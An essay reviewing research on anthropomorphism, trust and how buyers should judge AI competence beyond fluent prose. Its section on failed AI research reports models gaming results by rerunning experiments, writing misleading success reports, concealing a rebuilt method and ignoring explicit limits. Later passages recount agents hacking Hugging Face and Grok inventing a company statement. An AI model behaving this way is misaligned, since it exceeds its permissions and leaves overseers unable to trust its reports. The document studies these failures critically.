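Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, separated friendliness from ability more directly. The results cover 115 people with an average age of about 21, from a university's volunteer pool and the Los Angeles area. Of these, 57 talked to chatbots that differed in two kinds of empathy, and the other 58 took part in the experiment on warmth and competence. For that experiment, the researchers instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 model to show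 minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. Each participant asked each version two questions on an assigned subject, such as biology or relationships, then rated it on seven-point scales.

| Change in the chatbot | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, from minimal to maximal | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.53 |
| Competence, from minimal to maximal | no significant effect | +2.31 | +3.02 |

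People found the chatbot more human when it was warmer and trusted it more when it was more competent. Most of the gain came between the minimal and medium levels. Moving from medium to maximal competence added only about a third of a point of trust, and the same increase in warmth produced no reliable gain. The paper gives standardised effect sizes of 0.40 for warmth on human-likeness and 0.72 for competence on trust, but these equal the test statistic divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom, so they aren't comparable with the usual standardised differences. Differences in scale points are a better guide to the size of the effects.

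The participants may have been right to trust the more competent versions, since these presumably gave better answers. The model's instructions covered tone as well as content, so the effect of good answers can't be separated from that of a capable manner. The ratings also come from a small group of young people after very short exchanges. Still, a difference of more than two points on a seven-point scale is large, and it suggests paying more attention to how competent a chatbot seems, whereas most warnings focus on how friendly it is.

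In the other part of the experiment, trust in the chatbot rose by about half a point when it seemed to understand the user's feelings, but did not change significantly when it seemed to share them. Both behaviors made it seem more human. A vendor would therefore gain less trust from a line such as "That must be so upsetting for me too" than from evidence that the system had understood the customer's complaint.

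### Whether human-likeness raises trust

Much of the concern about anthropomorphism assumes that people trust a machine more when it seems human. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) collects evidence for this, including the autonomous vehicle experiment and one by Natarajan and Gombolay in which anthropomorphism was among the strongest predictors of trust in a robot and compliance with it. Colombatto and colleagues add that people were slower to lose trust in human-like agents after seeing them make mistakes. That would matter to a manager who relies on staff to notice when a system starts to fail.

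Results with chatbots are less supportive. At the end of the second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, participants could entrust up to 100 points to the AI in a game with real rewards. Those who had talked to the most human-like version entrusted almost the same amount as those who had talked to the least human-like one. The difference was 0.002 of a standard deviation, and further tests ruled out one as large as 0.2. People did write more to the human-like versions. Participants in Brazil also reported more trust in AI after using them, while those in Japan reported less after using the version with the human-like design but without the sociable manner. These national results are tentative, since each version had only about 100 participants per country. The conversations were also about matters like cooking, where misplaced trust does no harm.

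Colombatto and colleagues studied which beliefs about a system's mind are associated with following its advice. Their participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, so it was right about 62 per cent of the time, much like the participants. It contradicted the participants on 39 per cent of questions, and they switched in 58 per cent of those cases.

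People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched to its advice more often. Among people who attributed almost no experience to it, those who rated its intelligence ten points higher switched roughly three percentage points more often. Attributing more experience to it was weakly associated with switching less often. Attributing consciousness to it, which worries many critics of human-like AI, was not associated with taking its advice more often. But people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT also reported more general trust in it, which is a good reason to be wary of surveys that only ask people how much they trust a system.

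The researchers registered their plan before collecting data, which made it harder to pick out a convenient result, although they enlarged the sample when results from the first 200 participants were unclear on consciousness. The study can't show that believing ChatGPT is intelligent causes people to follow its advice, because the researchers didn't vary that belief. Somebody who had got good answers from ChatGPT for a year might both rate it as intelligent and follow its advice, and so might somebody unsure of their geography. About half the participants took the advice before they gave their ratings, and their ratings were similar to those of the others, so following the advice probably didn't produce the high ratings. But long-standing differences between people could still explain the correlation. To test for cause, an experiment would have to raise or lower one group's belief in the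 system's intelligence while keeping the advice the same.

The advice in this experiment was also just the name of a country, with no explanation or polished prose. Participants' beliefs about ChatGPT's intelligence therefore came from its reputation, from earlier use or from the researchers' introduction, which mentioned its "detailed and articulate responses". A business leader may likewise have decided how intelligent a system is before seeing it demonstrated.

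### Changing the words people use about AI

If human terms such as "knows" and "decides" mislead people, plainer descriptions should make them more cautious. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people and eight pairs of invented products, such as two legal advisers or two kinds of drone. They wrote two short pitches for each product, one using human terms such as deciding, choosing or telling, and one avoiding them. Each participant saw one product of a pair described in human terms and the other in plain terms, and chose which they would trust more.

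Across two rounds, people chose the product with the human wording in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51 per cent, which is not significantly different from half. The human wording seemed to help the recommendation systems and personal assistants and, in the first round, to hurt the drones. When the second round used a different type of human wording for each product, people still preferred it for the personal assistants, but the effect on the drones disappeared.

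The design may have hidden a real effect, because participants were choosing between two different products. One of the recommendation systems suggested hobbies and the other dealt with money. One participant preferred the first because less was at stake, and would probably have chosen it whatever the wording. Others relied on their own beliefs about machines, such as the idea that computers are better with numbers than with text. The pitches were also under 80 words, and nobody could try the products.

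Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* The 815 participants, all in the United States, read seven or eight pages of articles and answered questions about AI before and after. Half the articles were about language models and half about recommendation systems. For most participants, the researchers had edited the articles into two versions. One version said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

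The researchers compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. On 12 of 13 measures, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the result on the remaining measure was inconclusive. A separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI and came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. So a single reading can change people's views, but apparently through the information in the text rather than its choice of verbs.

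Both experiments tested one brief exposure, so they do not show whether years of hearing that AI "understands" have an effect. Hou and colleagues also asked about matters such as responsibility for harm and the future of doctors and teachers, not about trust in a product on sale. Even so, a company that replaced "the assistant knows your policy" with "the system searches your policy" in its training material should not expect staff reliance on the system to change much. The better reason to use the second wording is that, if accurate, it tells staff what the system does.

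The conflicting findings on trust make more sense if people trust a system mainly because they think it is competent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest this explanation for their own results, in which human-like chatbots seemed more human but no more competent, and gained no trust. A name and voice may have made the autonomous vehicle seem better at driving, which would explain why trust rose there. Fluent language could matter more than any of these design features, because people take it as a sign of competence. None of these experiments tested that. The plain chatbot with the robot emoji was a GPT-4o model like Alex and wrote just as fluently.

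### Linguistic pareidolia and the remedies

People see faces in clouds and in the fronts of cars, an effect known as pareidolia. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the similar impression that coherent, responsive language comes from a mind that understands or feels. The impression can persist when a person knows how it arises, as it can with a face in a cloud. The term describes a mismatch between the strength of the impression and the evidence for it, and Freire and colleagues accept that some attributions to AI systems may be correct. A system that seems to understand insurance may well be good at insurance. The term so far names a familiar experience, and no experiment in the review measures it separately from the ELIZA effect.

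The review also warns that executives who call a system "creative" or "intelligent" may base strategic decisions on unwarranted assumptions about its competence. That is plausible, but the assumptions could also come first. An executive already convinced of a system's ability will naturally call it intelligent, and banning the word would not change that belief.

Disclosure is the most common remedy. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and New York requires companion chatbots to repeat the notice every three hours. Such notices protect people who might otherwise think they are talking to a human, but a business leader who has just signed a contract for an AI system already knows what it is. Freire and colleagues agree that disclosure alone may do little, because users can keep responding to a system as if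 it were human even when they know it isn't. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested more active reminders, such as having a chatbot occasionally step out of its role, or asking users to adjust its personality so that they notice somebody designed it.

Experiments suggest that removing a system's human name, expressions of feeling and simulated typing would make it seem somewhat less human. There is much weaker evidence that this would correct an inflated view of the system's competence. Some human touches also make software easier to use, so Freire and colleagues recommend dropping those that go beyond what a system needs for its purpose, particularly in settings such as medicine where people may rely on it heavily.

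Teaching people how the technology works does not always lower their opinion of it. After week-long workshops in which school students programmed Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, they thought it *more* intelligent and felt closer to it, and their sense of its human-likeness did not significantly decrease. The students may simply have learned what Alexa could do. Without a measure of Alexa's actual ability, we can't tell whether their higher opinion was mistaken. Few of the studies that Freire and colleagues review change the human framing and measure the effect, and many use short tasks or one-time surveys, so the case for any of these remedies rests more on argument than on trials.

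Some proposals deal with competence directly. A system can link each statement to a source or warn that an answer is uncertain. Freire and colleagues caution, however, that a link doesn't guarantee that the answer came from the source, and that a model's stated confidence may be badly calibrated. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) considers showing several answers to the same question together, because most chatbots show only one, which hides how much their answers vary. A manager can do this with an existing product by submitting the same disputed claim ten times. If the system recommends payment six times and refusal four times, in equally assured prose, the manager learns something about its reliability that a single answer would not have shown. Ten identical answers would show only that the system is consistent, and somebody would still have to check whether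 the claim should be paid.

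## What fluent language shows about a system's abilities

People infer intelligence from fluent speech because, until recently, nearly every fluent speaker they met was a person. The inference could still be a good one. Philosophers have argued about it since the seventeenth century, and several have given serious reasons to treat conversation as evidence of intelligence.

### Conversation as a test

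René Descartes held that the only reliable outward sign of thought was using words or other signs in ways that suit the circumstances. As Freire and colleagues explain, he could imagine a machine that uttered particular words in response to particular stimuli, but not one that responded aptly in the endless variety of situations people can handle. ELIZA was much like the machine he imagined, with stock replies for a few dozen keywords and filler for everything else. Descartes cared about the range of apt replies, so good grammar alone would not have persuaded him that a machine could think.

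Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game that tests a machine through conversation. An interrogator first exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. In the version researchers usually run today, the interrogator tries to tell a person from a machine.

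Turing chose a question-and-answer format because it can cover almost any area of human activity. His sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame. The witness declines to write the sonnet and finds the checkmate. For the sum, it pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, but the correct answer is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, and may have meant it as the kind of slip a person would make. An interrogator who doesn't check the sum learns that the witness can reply with a number, but not whether the number is right.

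Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Machines now do much better than he predicted. Erika Johnson reports for the University of California that judges in a 2025 test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human.

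Passing Turing's test proves that a model can be mistaken for a person, but how much it reveals about the model's other abilities depends on what the judges asked and whether they could check the answers. Turing's rules let witnesses brag as much as they liked but did not let judges demand practical demonstrations. A buyer who only chats with a system likewise hears claims without seeing them demonstrated. Failing the test would not prove that a machine lacked ability, because Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason.

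### The case that AI systems are already intelligent

Early in 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argue that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They say general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. In their view, it does not require perfection or mastery of every task, since no individual person has either.

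According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into tiers, the lowest being ordinary literacy and conversation. They hold that the leading models have reached the expert tier, which includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. Above it they place revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They judge models the way people judge each other. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that nobody peers inside other people's heads "to verify understanding", and that people infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving.

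Chen and colleagues answer many of the usual objections to calling language models intelligent by comparing them with people. Hallucinations don't rule out intelligence, they argue, because people also have false memories and state them confidently. Lacking a body doesn't rule it out either, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They would also call an oracle intelligent if it gave accurate answers only when somebody asked, even though it set no goals of its own.

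Some philosophers who discussed the comment on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, were not convinced. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment begins by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismisses tasks that involve movement as an "anthropocentric" demand. Another reader objected to its comparison with human error, arguing that a philosophy professor can say roughly what they know less well, while a model's mistakes are unpredictable. That claim is too strong, because the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had an internal confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, although people could not see it from the models' prose.

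Will Conner's objection bears more directly on business. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and he thinks the example of the oracle does little to answer this. A claims department, for example, needs someone to notice that a repair firm's invoices have gradually risen, even when nobody has asked about them. An oracle could not help with that, however accurate its answers, because it only responds to questions.

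An executive could also accept the whole argument and still decide not to buy a system. Chen and colleagues treat reliability, speed and profitability as commercial demands that have little to do with whether a system is intelligent. Nearly every adult has general intelligence in their sense of the term, but an insurer would not put a randomly chosen adult in charge of claims.

### Right answers without understanding

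In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an objection that Ned Block made famous decades ago, against defining intelligence as the production of intelligent behaviour. A machine would pass any typed test if it looked up its replies in a table that listed every conversation a person could type in an hour, with a sensible next reply beside each one. But nobody would call the machine intelligent. Whatever intelligence went into the replies belonged to the people who wrote the table.

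No one could build such a table. Even 300 characters from a 30-key keyboard can be arranged in about 10 to the power of 443 ways, and the visible universe contains roughly 10 to the power of 80 atoms. Maudlin knows this and replies that the argument is about concepts. If an unintelligent system can in principle produce the right behaviour, then intelligence can't consist of behaviour alone. He seems right about that. But a buyer treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence rather than as a definition of it, and for that purpose the impossibility of the table matters a great deal. A real system that answers thousands of unfamiliar questions well can't have stored all the answers, so it must work them out in some way that needs less storage.

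Maudlin also argues that it is not a prejudice to want more evidence from a machine than from a person who gives the same answers, because the observer knows that the two came about differently. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough if the shopper learns that many people have been making imitation fruit and that some of it may be on the shelf. Chen and colleagues don't fully answer this argument.

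In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to match the symbols and send back excellent answers. The person understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't either, because it too only manipulates symbols by rule. The usual reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and room. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room, and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

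Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese, but an insurer doesn't need to settle the question. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so customers would have no complaints if it handled the company's Chinese correspondence. Even if his argument is sound, it gives no reason to expect errors.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, and their argument predicts errors. In their thought experiment, as Freire and colleagues summarise it, a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them and eventually impersonates one of the pair. It can keep up a plausible social exchange, but fails when a good reply depends on connecting words to circumstances it can't observe. Bender and other colleagues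 later used the phrase "stochastic parrot" to warn against inferring understanding from fluent output.

Defenders of language models reply that the octopus might learn more than Bender and Koller allow. On one theory, a word gets its meaning largely from its role in inference. For example, calling something a dog implies that it is an animal, and text is full of such connections. There is also experimental evidence. Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered this representation, the model's behaviour changed. Gurnee and Tegmark found representations of place and time in Meta's Llama-2 models. Freire and colleagues caution that researchers can sometimes extract information from a model that the model doesn't use reliably. The Othello experiment partly answers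 this concern because the model's behaviour depended on the representation, but Othello is much simpler than the work of a claims department.

The octopus also represents many current systems poorly, because they can search a company's records and run calculations. The argument's practical point still holds in a narrower form. If last month's quarrel with a repair firm happened by phone and nobody wrote it down, the claims system can't take it into account, but its letter to the firm will be just as fluent.

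### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. It lets English speakers say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before the verb, and recognize that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It depends on abilities that aren't specific to language, such as reasoning, knowing facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. A letter refusing an insurance claim can therefore be formally perfect but cite the wrong exclusion.

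The distinction comes from research on the human brain, much of it by Evelina Fedorenko, one of the paper's authors. Researchers scan volunteers' brains during a language task and another task, such as mathematics, and check whether the same areas are active. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, follow a computer program or think about what somebody else believes. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect.

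Mahowald and colleagues use this evidence against what they call the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. They also warn against the converse error, made by critics who conclude from a model's bad reasoning that it must be a poor model of language. The evidence from aphasia is less direct than it looks, because it shows that thought can survive the loss of language, while an executive at a demonstration infers thought from the presence of language. The brain scans are more relevant, but they show how human brains are organised, and a machine could be organised differently.

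The account of the brain also has critics. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, mention researchers who think it relies too heavily on brain scans, and others who reject the separation of formal from functional language use altogether. Hanna and colleagues looked for the same division inside five language models. For each of five formal and five functional tasks, they searched for a circuit, a small part of the model that can perform the task when the rest is disabled. A formal task might be choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet".

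The results were mixed. Circuits for formal tasks shared few components with circuits for functional tasks, as the theory would predict. But the formal circuits also shared few components with each other, so the models had no single language network like the one Fedorenko describes. When the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another task, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, so a division did appear in that test.

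*Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* reports tests of a model at successive stages of training. The model began to write well-formed prose after processing between 5 and 13 billion tokens, but its scores on school mathematics, world knowledge and common sense did not make a matching jump in that period. This model's fluency was therefore not a sign that it had gained those other abilities.

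None of this limits what a model can learn. Mahowald and colleagues described functional competence as patchy in the models they examined, but also noted that people put much of their knowledge and reasoning into writing, where a model can learn it. Hanna and colleagues noted that additional training had already markedly improved models' reasoning. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* sensibly uses the distinction between formal and functional competence to ask which kinds of competence a system has, rather than whether it is an empty parrot or a subject that fully understands. Buyers now have little reason to doubt a system's formal competence.

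### How far fluency should change a buyer's mind

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. The easiest version uses odds. A probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1. To update a belief, multiply the odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the candidate is able ÷ chance of the evidence if the candidate is unable)

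Suppose that half of all applicants for a job can do it, and that 80 per cent of the able applicants speak fluently, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Fluency is then four times as common among able applicants, a ratio of 4, so an interviewer who hears a fluent applicant should raise the estimated chance that the applicant can do the job from 50 to 80 per cent. Nearly all AI systems write fluently, whether or not they can do the job, so for them the ratio is close to 1, as it was for single polished answers. All the figures in the table are invented, and they overstate how much job interviews reveal about ability.

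| Evidence | Chance if able | Chance if unable | Ratio | Probability of being able, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant speaks fluently | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| An AI system writes fluently | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| An AI system answers a hard question correctly | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| An AI system answers a hard question wrongly | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |

Fluent writing is almost no evidence that an AI system is capable, and no evidence that it is incapable. A likelihood ratio of 1.02 is slightly above 1, so good prose supports a sceptic who says "it's only good with words" no more than it supports an enthusiast. A buyer with strong grounds for putting the chance that a system is capable at, say, 90 per cent should still put it at about 90 per cent after reading its elegant answers, and would be wrong to lower the estimate because the system sounds like a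 salesman.

Correct answers are stronger evidence of ability than polished ones. In the table, one correct answer to a hard question raises the probability to 60 per cent. If the questions are independent, the ratios multiply, so ten correct answers in a row give a ratio of about 58 and a probability of about 98 per cent. On the same assumption, ten polished answers that nobody checks raise it to only 55 per cent. A wrong answer divides the odds by four, which more than cancels three correct ones.

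Long and varied questioning is therefore still informative, as Descartes and Turing thought, as long as somebody can tell whether the answers are right. The questions should vary because the ratios multiply only for independent questions. If a system can explain one exclusion clause, it can probably explain four more, so five such questions provide little more evidence than one. The chief operating officer would learn more by asking about one exclusion clause, one set of repair invoices, one pair of photographs and one claim in which the customer has changed their story, provided that an experienced claims handler marks the answers.

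A longer conversation adds hardly any evidence of a system's abilities if the listener doesn't check what it says. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of dealing with an agent soon disappears with ELIZA but survives sustained conversation with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more convincing performance might simply strengthen the ELIZA effect.

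### Mathematical proofs and failed research

AI systems have now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People reported AI-written proofs once or twice a year in 2024 and 2025, then in large numbers in 2026, according to Sean Goedecke (2026) in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. Proofs are unusually good evidence of ability because mathematicians can check every step, and fluent writing can't make a false proof valid. Anyone who thinks language models only rearrange familiar phrases has to explain how they found proofs that nobody had written.

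The leading models did much worse at a different kind of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its mistakes. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. It had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

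On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models then wrote reports that made the work sound successful. When they stopped making progress, they had kept repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs will look like an improvement even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). Its report mentioned these reruns only in passing, and Sol's report did not mention its own at all. Both reports explained in detail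 mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

Two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing this. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several experiments produced poor results. As Astra's score illustrates, a correct answer on a published example is weaker evidence of a system's ability, because the system may have memorised it.

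The experiment covers only one invention, and the standard was high. SDPO was a success that its inventors thought worth publishing, and many human researchers with the same time and equipment might also have failed to match it. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast. But a similar trial points to some of the same weaknesses. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents dropped their most ambitious targets within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They responded to criticism by adding caveats, and ignored explicit limits on the length of their papers.

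AI systems can still contribute substantially to research. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that agents at AI companies write code, repair research software and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems developing their own successors without human help.) METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

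These findings are compatible, because a system can double the speed of a laboratory in which people choose the problems and check the results, and still fail when it has to run a project alone. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65 per cent on everyday tasks from Epoch AI's office. The systems write well in all these settings, so an executive who read only Sol's report would have had little reason to suspect that its method was nearly worthless.

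### When human terms help

The inflated reports would not have surprised anyone who thought of the models as ambitious junior researchers facing a deadline with no results. Goedecke argues that treating AI agents as human-like is generally the best approach available, and that it lets people predict the agents' behaviour much better than treating them as stochastic parrots does.

Goedecke's main example is an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents divided into planners and executors, and worked on tasks that helped the group without immediately benefiting themselves. Some argued or refused to cooperate, and others were persuaded to sacrifice themselves for the rest. Goedecke argues that regarding the agents as human-like explains all these behaviours, whereas regarding them as ordinary computer programs requires a new explanation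 for each. Developers train these systems on human writing and then to have a personality, so some resemblance to people is to be expected.

This applies Dennett's intentional stance to agents instead of a chess program. Goedecke compares it to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which helps people predict what the company will do without implying that it has feelings. He thinks whether AI systems are conscious is an open question, but his argument doesn't depend on the answer.

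Goedecke explained the hack after it had happened, which is weaker evidence than predicting it would have been. People behave in so many ways that he could also have called the agents human-like if they had stopped and reported the problem. Calling an agent "human-like" helps to forecast its behavior only if someone specifies what sort of human and in what situation. Goedecke also concedes that parrots trained on human writing might be expected to act like humans, in which case both views lead to much the same predictions. Still, a manager who asks "What would an employee do if I rewarded results and never checked them?" will probably think of more ways for an agent to go wrong than one who thinks only about software faults.

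Human terms are much less reliable when a system describes itself. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) gives an example. After xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of young girls, a user asked it to write a heartfelt apology. The reply included the claim that xAI was reviewing the matter, and major news organisations reported it as a statement from the company, which had issued no such statement. Grok had written the kind of apology the user requested without investigating anything.

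Publishers suing Google over copyright cited Gemini, Google's model, as having "confirmed" that its training data included the novel *The Fifth Season*. A person's admission to having read a book is good evidence, because people usually remember what they have read. A model can't consult its training data after training, so its answer is no better than a plausible guess. One of the publishers' law firms said the case didn't depend on Gemini's answer, because Gemini had also reproduced long passages word for word.

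A claims system may write "I have reviewed the whole file". A claims officer would usually believe an experienced colleague who wrote this, but for the system it is a normal way to begin a letter. The officer can check the statement against the software's record of which documents it opened.

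## How people predict an AI system's performance from a few examples

Suppose an experienced claims handler checks every answer the insurance system gave at its demonstration and finds them all correct. The chief operating officer still has to predict how the system will do on thousands of claims it hasn't been tried on. If the system were a new employee, the officer could reason that someone who can untangle a dispute between three insurers can presumably read the date on an invoice, and that someone who misreads the date shouldn't be given the dispute. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for applying this reasoning to machines. People who do so assume that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI system.

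### Why an easy mistake counts for so much

Projection starts from a sensible model of people. The chance that somebody solves a problem rises with the person's ability and falls with the problem's difficulty. Many standardised tests rely on a logistic formula of this kind:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Here e is about 2.718, and the chance is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty. Suppose an able candidate has an ability of 2 and a weak one 0, while an easy problem has a difficulty of −2 and a hard one 2. An observer starts out thinking a candidate is equally likely to be able or weak, watches one attempt, and updates by Bayes' rule.

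| Result | Chance if able | Chance if weak | Probability of being able, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 88% | 53% |
| Solves a hard problem | 50% | 12% | 81% |
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 12% | 13% |
| Fails a hard problem | 50% | 88% | 36% |

Success on an easy task hardly changes the observer's mind, because weak candidates nearly always succeed at it too. Success on a hard task is strong evidence of ability, and failure on an easy one is even stronger evidence of weakness.

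To judge a machine, the observer needs to know how difficult the problem is for that machine, and seldom does. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people use a mixture instead:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI system

λ (lambda) is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection irrational. A user who knows little about a system may have no better starting point than how hard a task is for people, and the predictions are wrong only to the extent that the task's difficulty for the system differs from its difficulty for people.

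Many people find it hard to write a clear, tactful letter about an exclusion clause, but it is easy for a language model. An officer who assumes the task is as hard for the model as it is for people will become much more confident in the system after reading the letter, even though success at an easy task should barely change that confidence. Dreyfuss and Raux didn't test this case, but this mistake would explain why good prose leads people to expect strong performance on other work.

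### What people expected of ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux wanted a set of tasks whose difficulty for people was a poor guide to a machine's performance. They gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test to adults recruited online and collected about 40 answers to each. They measured a problem's difficulty by the percentage of people who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave ChatGPT 3.5 each problem once. It solved 82 per cent, compared with about two-thirds for the average person, and it failed roughly one in five problems whether people found them easy or hard.

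Other participants then solved ten of the problems themselves and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person (222 participants) or ChatGPT (911 participants) had solved each one. Accurate estimates earned a bonus. For every ten-point rise in a problem's difficulty, participants lowered their estimate by nearly 7 points for a person and by about 3 points for ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT a chance of about 90 per cent on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest, although its real success rate was about the same on both. Their estimates barely predicted which problems ChatGPT had solved, explaining 0.2 per cent of the variation in its results.

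The slope for ChatGPT is probably gentler partly because of a general belief that computers are good at maths, since the participants who were most optimistic about other people produced nearly the same slope. It could also be gentler because people only partly believe that a machine finds the same things hard as they do.

Next, 809 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard problem, saw its result on a different problem, and revised their estimates. Their revisions followed the pattern in the table above. In the paper's regression estimates, a success raised their forecasts by about 13 points more if it came on a hard problem than on an easy one, and a failure lowered them by about 5 points more if it came on an easy problem than on a hard one. Similarity to the hard problem in question can't by itself explain why successes on hard problems counted for more,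 because it should have made failures on hard problems count for more too, and they counted for less.

### All or nothing

A firm can put a system to work and watch the results instead of relying on one or two answers. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection can persist even then. In their example, people solve 78 per cent of easy problems and 23 per cent of hard ones, while an AI system solves 66 per cent of both. The best plan is to give the hard problems to the AI system and the easy ones to people.

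Suppose a firm starts with this plan and projects completely. It sees the AI system solve 66 per cent of the hard problems, far more than people do. On a single scale of ability, anything that beats people on hard problems must also beat them on easy ones, so the firm gives the system the easy problems too. It now sees a success rate of 66 per cent on both kinds, which no single level of ability can produce if the system finds the same things hard as people do. The firm settles for the level that best fits the results, which under the logistic formula implies success rates of about 90 per cent on easy problems and 42 per cent on hard ones. Both are better than people's rates, so the firm keeps using the system for both kinds of problem and has to attribute the disappointing easy results to bad luck.

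If there are equal numbers of easy and hard problems, the formula implies that the firm can settle on using AI for everything only if the AI system's success rates on the two kinds add up to more than people's. Here the AI system's rates add up to 132 and people's to 101. An AI system that solved 40 per cent of each kind would total only 80, so the firm would end up rejecting it, even though it would solve many more of the hard problems than people do.

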